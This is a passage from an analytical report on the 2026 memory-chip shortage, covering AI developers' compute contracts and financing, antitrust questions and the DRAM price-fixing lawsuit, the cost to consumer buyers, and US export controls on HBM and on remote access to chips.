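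A firm memory order would make most sense for OpenAI alongside a firm production plan for Jalapeno or a later chip. Without that plan, OpenAI would be betting on memory prices. That bet would have paid off very well in 2026, but a five-year contract signed when prices were near their peak could lose a lot of money.

### Renting out spare capacity

A company that can easily rent out its spare chips can risk ordering more. Google has the most established way of doing this because about half of its machine learning capacity already goes to its cloud business. If its own services need less than it forecast, it can offer more to customers. Covering a shortfall is harder because Google can't take back capacity that customers have under contract.

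SpaceX built data centers quickly for its own AI models and now rents surplus capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. The original Anthropic contract alone was worth $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. Spare capacity can be this valuable in a shortage, but SpaceX now depends on a few competitors continuing to need its chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so their contracts with cloud companies determine whether they can rent out surplus capacity. If they can't, they should use a resale price of zero in the newsvendor formula.

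### Rationing inside a developer

A developer that runs short has to divide its capacity among research, training and paying users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and most of it went to research and development. Less than a third served customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. (He also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than the whole compute bill and probably includes other costs.)

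Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, almost seven times the cost of serving customers. The company spends heavily on research even though customers want more than it can supply, because it expects its future revenue to depend on better models. Customers can easily switch to a competitor with a better model.

Some users pay a fixed subscription, so their extra use adds costs but no immediate revenue. Businesses that pay by use are more profitable to serve when capacity is short. Usage limits are a simple way to ration subscribers' access. *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute* describes how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reached their limits in early 2026, and how Anthropic raised the limits after it rented Colossus 1.

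Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. When compute is short, a company can delay many small experiments more easily than it can interrupt a long training run.

Research compute works as a reserve for meeting customer demand. If Anthropic had used all its research compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, it could have met nearly four times as much demand, assuming the chips suited both jobs. But it would have fallen behind on its next models, so it can use only part of this reserve for long.

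### If revenue falls short

There were signs of resistance to AI costs in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a survey of nearly 1,000 companies published in June by the consulting firm Bain found that AI often hadn't delivered the value they expected, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, so any cutbacks were small compared with new demand.

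However, growth slowed from about 147% in the second quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, considers it possible that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames stronger competing models and expects growth to pick up again. One quarter isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Revenue could also fall short even with every chip in use, if competition forces developers to cut their prices.

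If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would fall about $163 billion short of the payments due by the end of 2030, before salaries and other costs. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had $131 billion on hand. In mid-November, it planned to raise up to $64 billion from its share offering and another $26 billion from a separate sale. Anthropic could therefore survive a few years without growth, but probably not the whole period unless it cut costs or renegotiated.

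#### Loans that depend on growth

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic missed those targets, it could lose some of that funding just when it needed the money. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the TPU lease, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The debt can also convert into Anthropic shares, in which case the company wouldn't have to repay it.

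If Anthropic misses certain payments, much of what it owes on its leases could come due immediately and its use of the Broadcom loan could be restricted, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. A temporary cash shortage could quickly become a much larger one.

#### Who would take the losses and the chips

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Its main evidence is that investors committed nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centers, much of it before the company's revenue surged. But most of the lending for chips depended on Broadcom's backing. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part, which Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't back. The part without backing is also repaid last, so Broadcom's backing explains only some of the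 difference in rates.

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the TPU systems sold. Broadcom would cover remaining losses on the supported debt up to a reported $29 billion. Google has made similar promises for the data centers in case Fluidstack, which leases them for Anthropic, stops paying rent. In another deal, worth a reported $35 billion, Anthropic rents from the cloud company Lambda, and Nvidia holds the data center lease, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*.

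These guarantees are most reliable if only one developer gets into trouble. Google could use the TPUs itself, and Broadcom could look for another customer. In a general slump, the chips would be worth less and the guarantors' own sales would be falling. Broadcom is especially exposed because it expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for AI computing in 2027.

A developer that commits to too much computing capacity could default and lose that capacity to the suppliers and lenders that helped pay for it. The chips would keep working, but those companies would decide who gets to use them.

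## Effects on competition

A company that reserves scarce memory or chips leaves less for its competitors. Every purchase in a shortage does this, so a reduced supply for rivals doesn't by itself show harm to competition. Economists and courts also ask whether the buyer gains by weakening its rivals and whether customers pay more as a result.

### Raising rivals' costs

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of an input or a market, or raising their cost of reaching it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) analyzes the second kind. A company that sells below cost to drive out a rival loses money first and may never recover it, whereas raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately. Rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, so the company can raise its own price even if none of them goes out of business.

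Buying up an input also raises the buyer's own costs, so the strategy is profitable only if the price of the final product rises by more than the buyer's extra cost per unit. Suppose a chip designer sells 100 chips and spends an extra $800 on memory it doesn't need, or $8 per chip. Its rivals now pay more for memory, and the market price of a chip rises by $12. If the designer still sells 100 chips, its revenue rises by $1,200 and it gains $400 overall. If the price rises by only $5, it loses $300.

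Foreclosure is most plausible when the buyer ties up a large share of supply, rivals have no good substitute, new suppliers take years to enter, and the buyer has enough power in its own market to raise prices there.

#### Chip designers

Nvidia comes close to meeting all four conditions. It used about 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Neither ordinary DRAM nor SRAM can replace HBM in most AI chips, and a new memory factory takes about three years. Nvidia also has power over many of its customers because they have written their software for its chips. It has less power over the largest customers, since Google and Amazon design their own chips and Anthropic runs its models on four kinds of chip.

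However, Nvidia shows little sign of reserving more memory than it uses. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, about 9% of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2025 went into Nvidia's stock of parts, which is not unusual for a company with fast-growing sales. In 2026, Nvidia moved toward shorter HBM stacks and halved the CPU memory in its Vera Rubin modules to build more systems. It would have little reason to save memory this way if it were hoarding memory to hurt its rivals.

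A start-up that designs AI chips may fail because it can't get high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Demand for Nvidia's products explains this lack of supply better than a plan to exclude competitors does, but chip buyers lose a potential supplier either way.

#### AI developers

The case is much weaker for AI developers. None is known to have a binding contract for a large share of the world's memory. OpenAI was probably the largest user of compute at the end of 2025, with about 11% of the capacity then running. Its customers can switch to competitors, which limits how much it could raise prices. Competitors can also rent different chips from different cloud companies, or redesign their models to need less memory.

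Burch (2026) suggests in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* that OpenAI may be trying to corner the memory supply so that people can't run AI models on their own devices. Burch writes for the research arm of Contrary, an investment firm, and presents this as a hypothesis. Burch compares OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, with the roughly 3 million that Burch estimates a 10-gigawatt Stargate project needs.

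The gap may be even larger. Burch allows half a wafer for each of 3 million server boards, which comes to only 1.5 million wafers.

But OpenAI's letters of intent didn't oblige it to buy these wafers. A South Korean presidential adviser quoted by Burch said the 900,000 wafers were for 2029.

The supposed motive is also doubtful, because OpenAI would pay the whole cost of cornering the market while every company that sells AI through the cloud would share the benefit. The shortage makes it harder to run models on phones and laptops, whoever caused it. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB of memory at 2 bytes per weight, and iPhones have had at most 12 GB.

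#### Cloud companies that also develop models

Foreclosure is more plausible when a cloud company rents chips to developers that compete with its own AI models. Google supplies Anthropic, for example, and also owns Google DeepMind. Refusing to supply a competitor pays if:

profit from the customers it loses to you > profit you give up by not supplying it

A chip shortage can make it profitable for a cloud company to refuse to rent chips to a rival AI developer. Suppose the company would earn a profit of 10 from the rental, while refusing would bring its own models customers worth 6. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, refusing leaves the company 4 worse off. In a shortage, another customer might rent the same chips at a profit of 9. The company then gives up only 1 in rental profit by refusing and still gains the 6, so it is 5 better off.

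During a shortage, a cloud company loses much less than usual by refusing to supply a competitor. It is also hard to prove that the company refused a customer for being a competitor, because it has to turn someone away. Google has a reason to keep supplying Anthropic because it has invested in the company, and a loss on that investment would offset part of what Google's own models gained.

#### New memory makers

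Long contracts can also shut out new suppliers by tying up their potential customers. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) that a buyer and an established seller can both gain from a contract that charges the buyer a penalty for switching. A new supplier then has to set its price low enough to make up for the penalty.

Micron's take-or-pay clauses could discourage customers from switching to cheaper new suppliers. A customer will buy from one only if it needs more memory than it has contracted for, or if Micron agrees to release it from the contract. Most of the contracts run until about 2030, so they cover the years when new factories could otherwise start to push prices down.

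The effect on competition should be limited as long as about half of the world's DRAM stays outside long-term contracts. The rapid growth of the Chinese company CXMT shows that a newer supplier can still find buyers.

### The case for long-term contracts

Memory makers can defend the contracts as insurance. Suppose a factory costs 50 to build and then earns either 90 or 20, with equal probability. The average profit is 5, but a cautious company may not accept an even chance of losing 30. A contract with a price floor and a ceiling could narrow the possible earnings to 65 and 45. The average profit is the same, but the company can lose no more than 5, so it is more likely to build. The buyer gives up the chance of very cheap memory and is protected from very high prices.

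Contracts also prevent what economists call hold-up. A memory maker will keep a finished factory running even at low prices, so large customers can push for a price too low to cover the cost of building it. A memory maker that expects this will build less.

The need for financing is a weaker defense in 2026 because SK hynix can afford to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year, as Nam reports.

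Both accounts predict that large buyers will sign long contracts in a shortage. They differ on what happens next:

| Evidence | If the aim is to exclude rivals | If the aim is to share risk | What is known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the memory | The buyer stores or resells much of it | Most of it goes into chips | Nvidia's known stock is modest |
| Contract terms | They limit sales to the buyer's rivals | They fix only volumes and prices | No published terms limit sales to rivals |
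| New factories | Makers build about as much as they would have anyway | Makers build more | SK hynix approved two factories after signing about ten customers |
| Treatment of other buyers | Makers refuse rivals that offer equal terms | Makers accept equal offers | Orders and refusals are confidential |

The timing of new factories gives the defense some support, but SK hynix had started its M15X and first Yongin factories before the five-year contracts became common. It approved two more in August 2026, after the contracts had become common, but prices had also risen very sharply by then, which would have encouraged building anyway. Board papers showing that SK hynix would have delayed a factory without its customers' commitments would be much better evidence.

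### What the law requires

US courts judge exclusive contracts mainly by how much of the market they close to competitors. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year contract for all the coal a utility needed at one plant, because it covered less than 1% of the relevant coal market. Later courts have often looked for a share of about 40% or more. They also consider how long the contract lasts and whether the parties have a good business reason for it.

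Nvidia buys well over 40% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but buying a large share is different from requiring suppliers not to sell to anyone else. In the early 20th century, the aluminum company Alcoa imposed such a restriction by getting power companies to promise not to supply other aluminum makers. A court order canceled those promises in 1912.

*Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007) concerned a company that simply bid too much. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the alder logs for sale in its region of the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a competing sawmill that had closed, accused it of paying too much for logs, and buying more than it needed, to drive competitors out. A jury awarded about $26 million, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict and required two kinds of proof:

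- The high bids raised the buyer's costs above the revenue from the products it made with the input.
- The buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later, by using its power as a buyer to push the input's price down.

Nvidia would almost certainly pass this test because it sells its chips at a large profit. An AI developer is a harder case. Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned in 2025, but most of its compute spending goes to research rather than to serving customers. The result could depend on whether a court counted research as part of the product's cost.

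The test is also a poor fit for a strategy of raising rivals' costs, which can be profitable from the start. Salop argued in 2005 that courts should treat overbuying of this kind separately and ask whether it harms consumers. The Supreme Court noted that a buyer might also recover its losses by raising the price of its own products if it competes with the same companies both to buy supplies and to sell products. AI chip designers compete with each other in both ways, but the Court didn't have to decide such a case.

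European law makes the accuser's case somewhat easier to prove. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and courts usually presume that a company with a stable share of 50% or more is dominant. The closest European rule to *Weyerhaeuser* comes from cases about selling too cheaply. In *AKZO* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that prices below average variable cost are presumed abusive, and that higher prices that still don't cover total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In *France Télécom* (2009), it added that regulators don't have to prove that the company could recover its losses.

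European courts can also consider the combined effect of many similar contracts, as the Court of Justice did with beer supply agreements in *Delimitis* (1991). That approach might suit the memory market better than looking at one buyer at a time, because about 40 long-term agreements together cover a large share of supply.

#### Cloud partnerships and Nvidia

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to shares of ownership or revenue, and some rights to be consulted or exercise control. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

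The staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing capacity, make it more expensive for the partners to switch suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. The staff didn't find that any company had broken the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added many suppliers, so switching is less of a concern, but the memory shortage makes the concern about access stronger.

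Nvidia has faced inquiries in several countries. French competition officials searched its offices in September 2023. A year later, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalized customers that also used other companies' chips. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. Such penalties would be most effective in a shortage, because a delay of a few months in receiving chips could cost a customer more than a higher price would.

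China's market regulator said in September 2025 that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in violation of the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, so it provides little evidence of how Nvidia divides scarce chips among customers elsewhere.

### The memory makers' profits

Competition concerns also apply to memory suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Its revenue was 32% higher than in the second quarter, according to Hsiao.

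Almost all of the growth came from higher prices or more valuable products. The growth rates that Nam reports imply that a year earlier revenue was about 24.4 trillion won and profit was 11.4 trillion, a margin of 47%. Revenue therefore rose by about 80 trillion won, while operating costs rose by only 8 trillion. If SK hynix had charged half as much in the third quarter of 2026 and nothing else had changed, its margin would still have been about 59%.

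#### Why high prices don't prove collusion

Prices this high can occur without any agreement between the sellers. Memory buyers don't cut their purchases much when prices rise, because a server or phone can't work without memory. Suppose each 10% increase in price reduces purchases by about 2%, which economists call an elasticity of −0.2. If buyers want 25% more memory at the old price and factories can't produce any more, the price has to rise until demand fits the supply:

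new price ÷ old price = 1.25^(1 ÷ 0.2) = 1.25^5 ≈ 3.1

A 25% increase in demand thus roughly triples the price, even if every seller runs its factories at full capacity.

Each of the three memory makers also has reason to limit output, even without coordinating with the others. If a company with a third of the market increases its output by 3%, total supply grows by 1% and the price falls by about 5%. The company's revenue falls by about 2%, so it would earn less even if the extra memory cost nothing to make.

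This explanation is less convincing over several years, when buyers have time to adjust. If the elasticity were −1, the same 3% expansion would lower the price by only 1% and raise the company's revenue by 2%. Refusing to expand for years therefore needs another explanation. The sellers may fear a glut, with good reason after their losses in 2023, or they may have agreed to hold back.

DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December, according to Burch. This is evidence against collusion to hold back finished memory, because stocks would probably have risen if sellers had been doing that. It doesn't show whether the companies had agreed to produce less.

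#### The cartel of 1999–2002

Courts take the possibility of collusion seriously partly because memory makers have colluded before. The US Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) describes how Samsung and its competitors met, agreed on prices for particular customers and quoted those prices. They then exchanged sales information to check that everyone kept to the agreement. The direct victims were six computer makers: Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway.

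SK hynix's predecessor, Hynix, paid $185 million, and the German company Infineon paid $160 million. The investigation led to charges against four companies and 18 people, and to more than $730 million in fines, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time*.

The European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for their part in the cartel (*Antitrust*, 2010). Micron also took part but paid nothing because it had told the Commission about it in 2002. In the US, a Micron sales manager served six months of home detention for withholding and altering documents.

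The European case involved ten producers, while three companies make most DRAM today. Companies in a smaller group can more easily watch and anticipate each other's decisions, so they have less need for secret meetings. This makes high prices more likely even without an illegal agreement, and makes it harder to tell when there is one, because lawful caution can look the same.

#### The 2026 lawsuit

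On June 25, 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five states sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM, and say prices rose 697% in 18 months. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case as a "repackaged version" of one that an appeals court had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

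That earlier case concerned supply cuts in 2016–2018 and failed in 2022. US law allows competitors to copy each other's decisions, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Without direct evidence of an agreement, plaintiffs need "plus factors", additional facts that suggest one. The appeals court accepted that the old convictions supported the plaintiffs' theory but found nothing beyond conscious parallelism, according to Morrison & Foerster's *This Week at the Ninth*. In a related complaint, buyers of electronic devices also failed to show that the alleged conspiracy had made them pay more, according to an order published by FindLaw.

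Judge Noël Wise let the new case proceed on November 14, 2026 (LitNews, *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix*, 2026). She agreed with the companies, though, that their shift to HBM wasn't suspicious by itself, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began. She also gave no weight to their statements to investors or their meetings at trade conferences.

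She found other allegations more persuasive:

- All three companies decided to stop making DDR4, an older but still widely used kind of DRAM, within the same quarter of 2025.
- Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM factories.
- Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused long-term contracts to major buyers of ordinary DRAM, while all three companies signed them for HBM.
- Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand.
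- In January 2026, all three adopted nearly identical questions for vetting customers.

Much of the ruling depends on whether the companies could easily reverse their decisions, as 이 (2026), in *[단독] 美법원, 삼성·SK하이닉스 '되돌리기 어려운 D램 감산' 주목…판결문 입수*, points out. A company that briefly cuts production can restore it if its competitors don't follow, but a company that cancels a factory or abandons a product may lose customers for years, so it has more reason to want its competitors' agreement first.

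Some of this evidence has innocent explanations. Buyers exaggerate their needs in a shortage, so sellers need to check which orders are real. Wise noted that the vetting began years after the AI boom did, but the steepest price increases began only in late 2025, a few months before the vetting. The claim about refused contracts also looks weaker now that the companies have signed many long-term agreements for ordinary DRAM. The similar wording of the vetting questions and the nearly simultaneous exit from DDR4 are harder to explain.

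Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* stresses that the ruling doesn't mean the companies are guilty. At this stage, the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The companies' formal answers are due on December 7, 2026, and the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027. If the case continues, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which would be far better evidence than prices or public announcements.

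### The cost to buyers outside AI

Phone, computer and console makers compete with data centers for the same memory. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that phone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026 while the average price rises 27.6% to $581. Buyers would then spend about 6% more in total for fewer phones. The price of a given model will probably rise by less than 27.6% on average, because part of that increase comes from cheap models making up a smaller share of sales when memory is expensive.

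The increases are much larger for people who buy memory separately. Burke and colleagues compared store listings in September 2026 with those of a year earlier:

| Product | Change in average price |
|---|---|
| 32 GB DDR5 kit | +363% |
| 32 GB DDR4 kit | +294% |
| 2 TB NVMe solid-state drive | +137% |
| 2 TB SATA solid-state drive | +183% |

The price of a 64 GB DDR5 kit rose from $240 to $1,300–1,400. Microsoft raised Xbox console prices by $100–150 in August and said it expected its memory and storage costs to double again by the fall of 2027. A doubling would be much more than the 8–31% rise TrendForce forecasts for ordinary DRAM in 2027, though Microsoft's costs also include flash storage and may reflect older contracts that are expiring.

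Small companies that run their own servers face similar increases. Burke and colleagues found 512 GB of server memory, which used to cost $4,200, on sale for $23,811. They bought 128 GB for $1,060 in 2024 and found a similar product from a third-party seller for $6,800. These prices come from single listings, and large buyers pay less, but small companies often have to buy at listed prices.

Such companies can rent servers from a cloud provider instead, and Amazon has said that high hardware costs will lead more customers to consider this. Some cloud providers have price ceilings in their memory contracts, which give them an advantage over customers who buy their own servers whenever the market price rises above the ceiling. This is the effect Salop and Scheffman described, although the cloud providers didn't need to intend it and their own memory costs have risen too.

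## Export controls and national supply policy

Governments also decide who gets memory and AI chips. US rules have cut China off from most legal supplies of HBM since the end of 2024, and since November 2026 they have restricted Chinese companies' use of AI chips in other countries. South Korea, Japan and the United States use subsidies, tariffs and diplomacy to influence where memory makers build and whom they supply.

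### The HBM controls of December 2024

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which administers export controls, announced the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024. Companies now need a license to send HBM to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and the agency normally refuses one if the buyer's headquarters are in China.

The technical threshold is a ratio:

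memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack in gigabytes per second ÷ its area in square millimeters

The controls apply to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The agency set the limit low enough to catch all the HBM then in production. HBM2E, an older generation that Chinese chip designers used widely, moves about 460 gigabytes a second. If a stack covers 110 square millimeters, its density is about 4.2. A stack of HBM3E is roughly the same size and moves about 1,200 gigabytes a second, so its density is around 11.

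An exception for US and certain allied companies that operate in restricted countries covers some stacks with a density below 3.3, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS seeks to further strengthen export controls targeting China's advanced semiconductor industry*.

The threshold applies to HBM sold separately. Once HBM is part of an AI chip, the limits on chips apply instead. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that intermediaries had used this difference to supply Huawei. They used weak solder to attach HBM to cheap processors, shipped the packages to China legally, and left the buyer to remove the memory.

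#### Why the rule reaches Korean products

Samsung and SK hynix make their HBM in South Korea using American machines and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with certain US technology. A Korean company that ignored the rule could lose access to that technology, so foreign manufacturers comply in practice, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

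The United States also has more direct leverage over Samsung and SK hynix, whose large memory factories in China need American tools. The companies used to have standing permission to import these tools but now need a new US license every year, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

### Stockpiles and Huawei's output

The HBM controls took effect on December 31, 2024, four weeks after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so one month's shipments were enough for 875,000 chips.

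SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had collected 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million chips. With a reserve that large, the controls probably had little effect on Huawei's output at first. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That many chips would have used only about an eighth of the reserve, which suggests that processor dies were the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output several times higher. If that is right, the reserve was shrinking quickly.

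In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. It forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would require 4.8 million stacks.

Even 2 million stacks now looks too optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of November 25, 2026. Huawei ships HBM under its own brand but hasn't named the source. The DRAM dies could come from its reserve, a Chinese factory, or foreign suppliers reached through intermediaries. Estimates of Huawei's current output depend heavily on which of these sources it uses.

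Other evidence points to a shortage. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase output. Some bought it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other chip designers raised their prices by 20–50%, and that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened. The price increases are weaker evidence than the sources' accounts because memory has become more expensive everywhere.

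### China's replacement effort

CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers. In late October 2026, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has already begun making small quantities.

About 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. SK hynix began volume production of HBM3 in 2022 and of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is more than two and a half years behind if its product is counted as HBM3E, and about four years behind if it is judged by performance. CXMT has also sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

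An example shows how much yield matters. Suppose a wafer holds 500 dies, each stack needs eight, and the yield figures cover the whole process from wafer to finished stack. CXMT uses 10,000 wafers a month for HBM.

| Yield | Stacks per year | Chips with eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 million | 234,000 |
| 50% | 3.8 million | 469,000 |
| 70% | 5.3 million | 656,000 |

CXMT could nearly triple its HBM output without using more wafers if it matched SK hynix's yield. The same wafers could make ordinary DRAM, which is selling at record prices, so HBM is probably a poor commercial use of them. Government support for domestic AI chips and customers with no legal alternative help explain why CXMT is going ahead with HBM.

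Restricted access to chipmaking tools may limit CXMT for longer than its current yield does. The December 2024 rules also banned sales to China of 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three software tools, according to The Asia Group. CXMT can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that its three larger rivals use to print the finest circuits. It can use older machines with more processing steps, but each extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect.

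### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese designers have processor dies and customers but not enough HBM, while the four big US designers used nearly all of the world's supply in late 2025. If AI systems improve quickly over the next few years, a delay of two or three years in China's memory supply could matter a great deal, even if CXMT eventually catches up.

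Critics say the controls speed up Chinese self-supply. CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign HBM and perform worse, so Chinese designers would have little reason to buy it if they could get SK hynix's. CXMT would then have fewer customers while it learned to raise its yield.

The timing supports part of this argument. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters' sources, so the project may predate the December rule. But the United States had restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022, and China already had good reason to expect limits on memory. The HBM controls are unlikely to be the reason CXMT entered the market, but they probably brought forward its production and made its early output easier to sell.

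The two views are compatible because the controls can slow China's AI chip production now and strengthen its memory industry later. CXMT's yields are the best evidence of how well the controls are working. If they reach 50–60% within a year or two using the tools the company already has, the controls will have caused only a short delay. If they stay near 30%, the equipment restrictions are working.

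During the memory shortage, the controls cost South Korea little, because Samsung and SK hynix can sell all their HBM elsewhere. In a glut, they would lose sales and have more reason to press for looser rules. But the shortage also helps CXMT, which sells ordinary DRAM at very high prices and can spend the profits on HBM.

#### HBM inside exported chips

The United States has been less consistent about memory that is already part of a chip. On January 15, 2026, it began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming they should be denied, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). Exporters must certify that US customers have enough supply, submit the chips for independent testing and check who will use them. Sales also carry a 25% tariff and a 50% volume cap, according to Introl.

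An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, so 100,000 of them would bring 600,000 stacks into China. In the example above, CXMT would need almost four months to make that many at a 25% yield, and its stacks would be slower. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licenses, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

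A Chinese AI developer can avoid the shortage at home by using chips abroad, such as in Malaysia. Since 2023, the United States has restricted one way of doing this by requiring a license to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On May 31, 2026, the government confirmed that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

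Until November 2026, US rules let a data center rent a Chinese company chips that it could not have sold to that company, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The rules allowed this because the export control agency had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

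The rule of November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also applies if the data center's owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips.

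"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At mid-October transaction prices, 760 H100s cost about $1.5 million a month to rent. That many chips is enough to run many experiments and serve a modest product, but far too few to train a leading model. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers. A Chinese company might stay below it by renting small numbers of chips at several unconnected sites, but this would work much better for inference than for training, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

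Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The public can comment until January 19, so the details may still change. HBM sold separately is outside the new rule because the 2024 controls already cover it.

The government's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

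#### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. The Business Times reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), citing unnamed sources. The estimate is plausible because domestic AI chips are also scarce, but it applies only to a complete loss of access. Moonshot may keep some capacity under licenses or below the threshold, and it has already found ways to use less memory per conversation.

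The rule doesn't remove any chips from the world's supply. If Chinese companies have to leave data centers in Southeast Asia, the owners will look for other tenants, and in a shortage they should find them. Some of the capacity that Chinese developers lose will therefore go to their competitors.

### The US defense bill

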